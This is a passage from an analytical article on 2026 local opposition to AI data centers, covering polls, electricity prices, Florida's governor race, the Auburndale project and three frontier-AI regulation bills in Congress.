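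Part of that case is about jobs. In late July, six weeks before the bus set out, a spokeswoman for a new group called the Florida Digital Infrastructure and Security Alliance told a county board meeting in the small town of Palatka that she was there "simply to introduce ourselves". She then spent her time describing how data centers could help the economy of Putnam County, one of the poorer parts of Florida. *A data center roadshow launches in Florida* (Garcia, 2026) compares her to the salesman in *The Simpsons* who talks a town into buying a monorail.

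The comparison is funny but a little unfair. Few other companies offer to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in a poor county, and its commissioners would be careless not to listen. The better objection is that most of the jobs are in construction. Running a data center takes far fewer people than building one, and those it does employ, such as technicians, guards and maintenance workers, may not be the people who need work now.

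Tax revenue is a stronger argument, because a data center's equipment is worth so much and the center adds no students to local schools. Steidler pointed out after the July protests that Loudoun County, Virginia, has used this revenue to keep its property taxes low. How much a county gets depends on the deal it makes, since exempting the equipment from tax gives up much of the revenue.

OpenAI and Microsoft have also responded to the complaint about bills by publicly promising to pay for the energy costs of their data centers. Nvidia, Amazon and Google have described ways to use much less water, and Meta spent more than $6 million on a folksy advertising campaign in eight states and Washington, D.C. In most of the country, data centers have probably raised electricity prices less than storm damage and utilities' other investments have, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center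 protests locally*, an article for Fortune (Bove, 2026).

The effect is much bigger near large groups of data centers. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in residential areas that also have data centers. Household bills would not double, because wholesale power is only one part of them. The difference between the national and local findings explains why a national average doesn't reassure people in northern Virginia, who can be right about their own bills even if an executive is right about the country as a whole.

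Trump argues from competition with China, while Sacks argues that safety rules shield the leading firms from competitors. Sacks's argument doesn't fit Humans First, which sells no AI and would gain no market share from stricter rules. But local opposition to data centers could still help large companies. Google can pay lawyers in 20 counties at once and wait for years, while a start-up has to rent whatever computing power is available. The main markets have hardly any vacant space, so each blocked building could raise the rent for smaller firms. Kremer's supporters dislike concentrated wealth, so they have some reason to consider this effect.

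### What the polls asked

The companies are losing the argument with the public. In a Gallup poll published in May 2026, more than 70 percent of Americans were strongly or somewhat opposed to a data center in their area, most often because of its water and energy use and its effect on electricity prices, according to Bove. In the June Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77 percent said they worried about their electricity bills. *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards’* (Herrington, 2026) cites a March Pew survey in which more Americans thought data centers were bad than good for the environment, home energy costs and the quality of life nearby.

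These questions measure different things. Someone can worry about bills and still welcome a data center for the tax revenue, or object to the noise without expecting their bill to change. Only the Gallup question measures opposition to a building, and it is about one near the respondent, which people tend to dislike more than the same building elsewhere.

The national figures also don't show how many of Trump's own supporters oppose data centers. *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents* (2026), from the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, reports that three quarters of Americans are opposed, but that distrust of data centers is lowest among MAGA supporters. A majority of them could still be opposed. If a fifth of Americans are MAGA supporters and 80 percent of everyone else is opposed, a national figure of 75 percent would require 55 percent of MAGA supporters to be opposed. If 85 percent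 of everyone else is opposed, it would require only 35 percent. So Kremer may speak for either a majority or a large minority of the movement on this subject.

In the 2025 Pew poll that encouraged the founders of Humans First, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The question did not mention data centers or superintelligence, so respondents may have been worried about other things, such as homework, scams or a relative's heavy use of chatbots.

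### Do opponents live near data centers?

According to Bove's headline, only 8 percent of the people who oppose data centers live near one. The number comes from a survey of 6,872 registered voters that the advisory firm Milltown Partners published on June 22. The industry could use it to argue that opponents have nothing at stake.

The number doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the survey is better evidence of what people have noticed than of where they live. Later in the same article, Bove describes the 8 percent as the share of Americans who say they know for sure that a data center is near their home. Another 15 percent think there might be one. Pew, which measured distance, found that about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data center. Many of them must be unaware of it or not consider five miles near.

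It also undercounts the people most likely to protest. Residents of Victoria Ranch in Imperial live next to a field where a developer wants to build a data center. They would have to tell a pollster that there is no data center near them, and that would still be true if they blocked the project.

People can help pay for a data center's power lines without living near it. Milltown's respondents seemed to have this in mind, since 67 percent gave rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centers, while about half were concerned about the local environment.

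Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, has a different explanation. He told Bove that people with no data center nearby see the buildings as the embodiment of AI, and that "what they oppose is AI". If he is right, the neighbors' and safety researchers' complaints are closer than the speeches on the bus would suggest. One of Milltown's results supports him a little. Fifty-nine percent of voters objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations, which is a complaint about AI rather than water or noise. But that objection is about who gets the money, and voters who raised it might accept superintelligence if they received a share.

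Pew's finding that living close to a data center has little effect on people's opinion of it fits both explanations. Distance would matter little whether people were objecting to AI itself or to a bill that everyone in the state receives.

### Polls on slowing AI

Polls specifically about advanced AI also find majorities for caution. The Future of Life Institute's surveys remain the clearest on that subject. They found 64 percent against developing superintelligence until it is safe and 69 percent for a prohibition, though the institute campaigns for the policy it asked about. Novaknown reports a later poll, cited by the journalism institute Poynter, in which 68 percent backed a bill to slow AI down. Transformer's own poll, published in December, found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

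A slowdown is a weaker demand than a ban on superintelligence, and both are different from opposition to a data center. The percentages are all around 70, but they may not represent the same people. If 70 percent of people hold one opinion and 70 percent hold another, as few as 40 percent might hold both. Pollsters would have to ask the same people both questions, and report Republicans separately, to find out how many conservatives who object to a local data center also want to stop superintelligence.

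Trump's new name for AI will make this harder. Since September 29, the federal government has called all AI "Super Intelligence", including tools that help people write emails. If pollsters ask about superintelligence now, some respondents could be thinking of a machine smarter than humanity and others of ChatGPT. The institute's 2025 poll came before the order, so its respondents didn't have that reason to be confused.

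### Florida's race for governor

In Florida, Byron Donalds, a congressman from Naples, won the Republican nomination for governor largely because Trump had endorsed him. In July, Donalds said he opposed a statewide moratorium on data centers but supported efforts by cities and states to protect water supplies and electricity bills, according to *Byron Donalds opposes a statewide moratorium on data centers* (Newborn, 2026). His Democratic opponent, David Jolly, a former Republican congressman, promised to stop all data center construction for a year. By mid-September both were campaigning on the issue, according to *David Jolly, Byron Donalds turn AI data centers into Florida campaign battleground* (Saunders, 2026).

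Three heavily Republican Florida counties had already gone further than Donalds. On June 23, Hernando, Clay and Lake counties each advanced a 12-month moratorium on data centers. *3 Florida Counties Ban A.I. Data Centers In One Day* (2026), from the talk radio station Vero Patriot, calls these measures bans in its headline, but they were temporary and the counties had only advanced them. The commissioners had evidently decided, two months before Trump's post, that their voters would not punish them for turning away data centers.

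The industry supported Donalds. Garcia (2026), in *Data center interests have put $30 million into Florida campaigns*, counted more than $6 million in donations and advertising for him by October 15. American Mission Florida, a committee funded entirely by Leading the Future, spent just over $2 million of that on advertisements during the primary. Data center interests also gave more than $11 million to Republican campaigns for the state legislature and about $1.3 million to Democratic ones.

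Garcia's totals need some care because he defines a data center interest broadly. The biggest donors were the state's three large electric utilities, NextEra Energy, Duke Energy and TECO Energy. They want data centers as customers, and NextEra's chief executive told investors on October 1 that the company would announce a big project by the end of the year. But Florida's governor also appoints the commissioners who set electricity rates, so the utilities would have had good reasons to give money to the likely winner even without AI. The $2 million from Leading the Future, though a smaller sum, is much better evidence of what the AI industry itself wanted.

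Donalds won in November and afterward repeated a campaign promise on X: "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." According to *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (Commander, 2026), he also promised to protect residential neighborhoods, water and electric bills.

The result is weak evidence of how voters felt about data centers. Florida has many more registered Republicans than Democrats, and Trump carried the state easily in 2024, so a Republican with his endorsement began well ahead. Both candidates also criticized uncontrolled construction. Jolly wanted to stop all data centers for a year, while Donalds wanted to let counties block individual projects permanently, so a resident who hated data centers had reason to vote for either. Leading the Future can't easily claim credit for the victory, because its advertisements ran in the primary,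 where Trump's endorsement mattered a great deal.

Donalds's promises are better evidence. He had the president's support and several million dollars from companies that want to build or supply data centers, yet he told voters that any community could refuse a data center. That is close to the position of Humans First, which also opposes a statewide moratorium. This doesn't show that the group persuaded him. He had taken most of this position by July, before the bus tour, and the votes in Hernando, Clay and Lake counties gave him a reason unrelated to Kremer. Nationally, Democrats won control of Congress on the same day, but midterm elections usually go against the president's party, and data centers were one issue among many.

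### Auburndale

A proposed data center tested Donalds's promise before he took office. Developers want to build the Auburndale Technology Center in a Polk County city of 22,000 people between Tampa and Orlando. In November, James Fishback, who had unsuccessfully sought the Republican nomination for governor, wrote to Donalds asking him to use his full authority to stop the project. The Center Square's *Fishback calls on Donalds to oppose Auburndale data center* quotes Fishback's claim that the finished site could use as much electricity as 500,000 homes. That would be roughly 600 megawatts, using the same conversion as for the Imperial project. More than 100 homes and two schools with about 1,300 students are within a mile of the site.

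The developers say that the data center would pay all its own electricity costs, use much less water because of a closed cooling system, and have an economic impact of $461 million on the region. Paying for its own electricity would meet the part of Trump's July condition that concerns power. The $461 million comes to about $21,000 per Auburndale resident, but "economic impact" usually counts spending that only passes through the area, including the wages of construction workers who then go home. The city would be wiser to ask how much tax it will collect each year.

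Hundreds of residents came to object, including more than 500 at one public workshop, according to Fishback. City officials were moving ahead with the plans anyway. Jordan Helms, the vice mayor, said the project had gone from an idea to permit applications in 45 days, faster than anything else he had seen. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Commander that the turnout was a "pretty good indication" that most residents didn't want it. The turnout is some evidence of that, but people who don't mind a data center rarely attend meetings to say so.

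Donalds did not say whether elected officials or residents speak for a community. The two groups disagreed in Auburndale, as they had in Imperial. If the city commission speaks for Auburndale, he may be able to keep his word without taking any action. His staff did not immediately respond to questions from either publication.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

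The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, introduced the original version on July 23 with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They wanted uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, so that companies wouldn't face differing state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had cosponsored the bill, later revised it, but Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The bill is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

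Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing, as under Trahan's bill. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable when a model did something unintended that harmed someone else. Regulators could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research.

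Celeste Maloy of Utah is the draft's only Republican backer. The bus tour stopped in her state in September, but no published account connects her support with the tour or with the fight in Box Elder County.

They also don't connect any of the three proposals with the protests. The FRONTIER Act appeared five days after the July demonstrations and a day after Kremer met lawmakers in Washington, but Congress doesn't write and negotiate a bill like that in five days. Hashim and colleagues don't mention the protests when they describe how vague promises in Congress turned into detailed legislation.

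In September, AI safety groups gave their own reasons in a letter to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the letter, which it had signed with many other organizations, including the Future of Life Institute and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The signers asked for binding government standards because of that summer's incidents with groups of AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers (ARI, 2026). They also cited rising public concern about "quickly advancing AI risks", but did not mention power bills or zoning. Humans First was not listed among the signing organizations, although the Center for AI Safety had lent it the money to get started.

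Some Republicans do see AI as an electoral problem. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas argued in Transformer's series on the 2028 election that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. A rally in Brigham City is most likely to lead to a federal law by making politicians worry about votes, but that influence is indirect, and those politicians may prefer to address electricity bills.

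One provision of the SAFE AI Act draft could matter to both kinds of protester. It would let regulators limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", the largest of which is compute, as well as the growth of capabilities. A strict limit on training compute would slow the labs and might also reduce the number of data centers they need. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, and developers could start building many data centers in that time.
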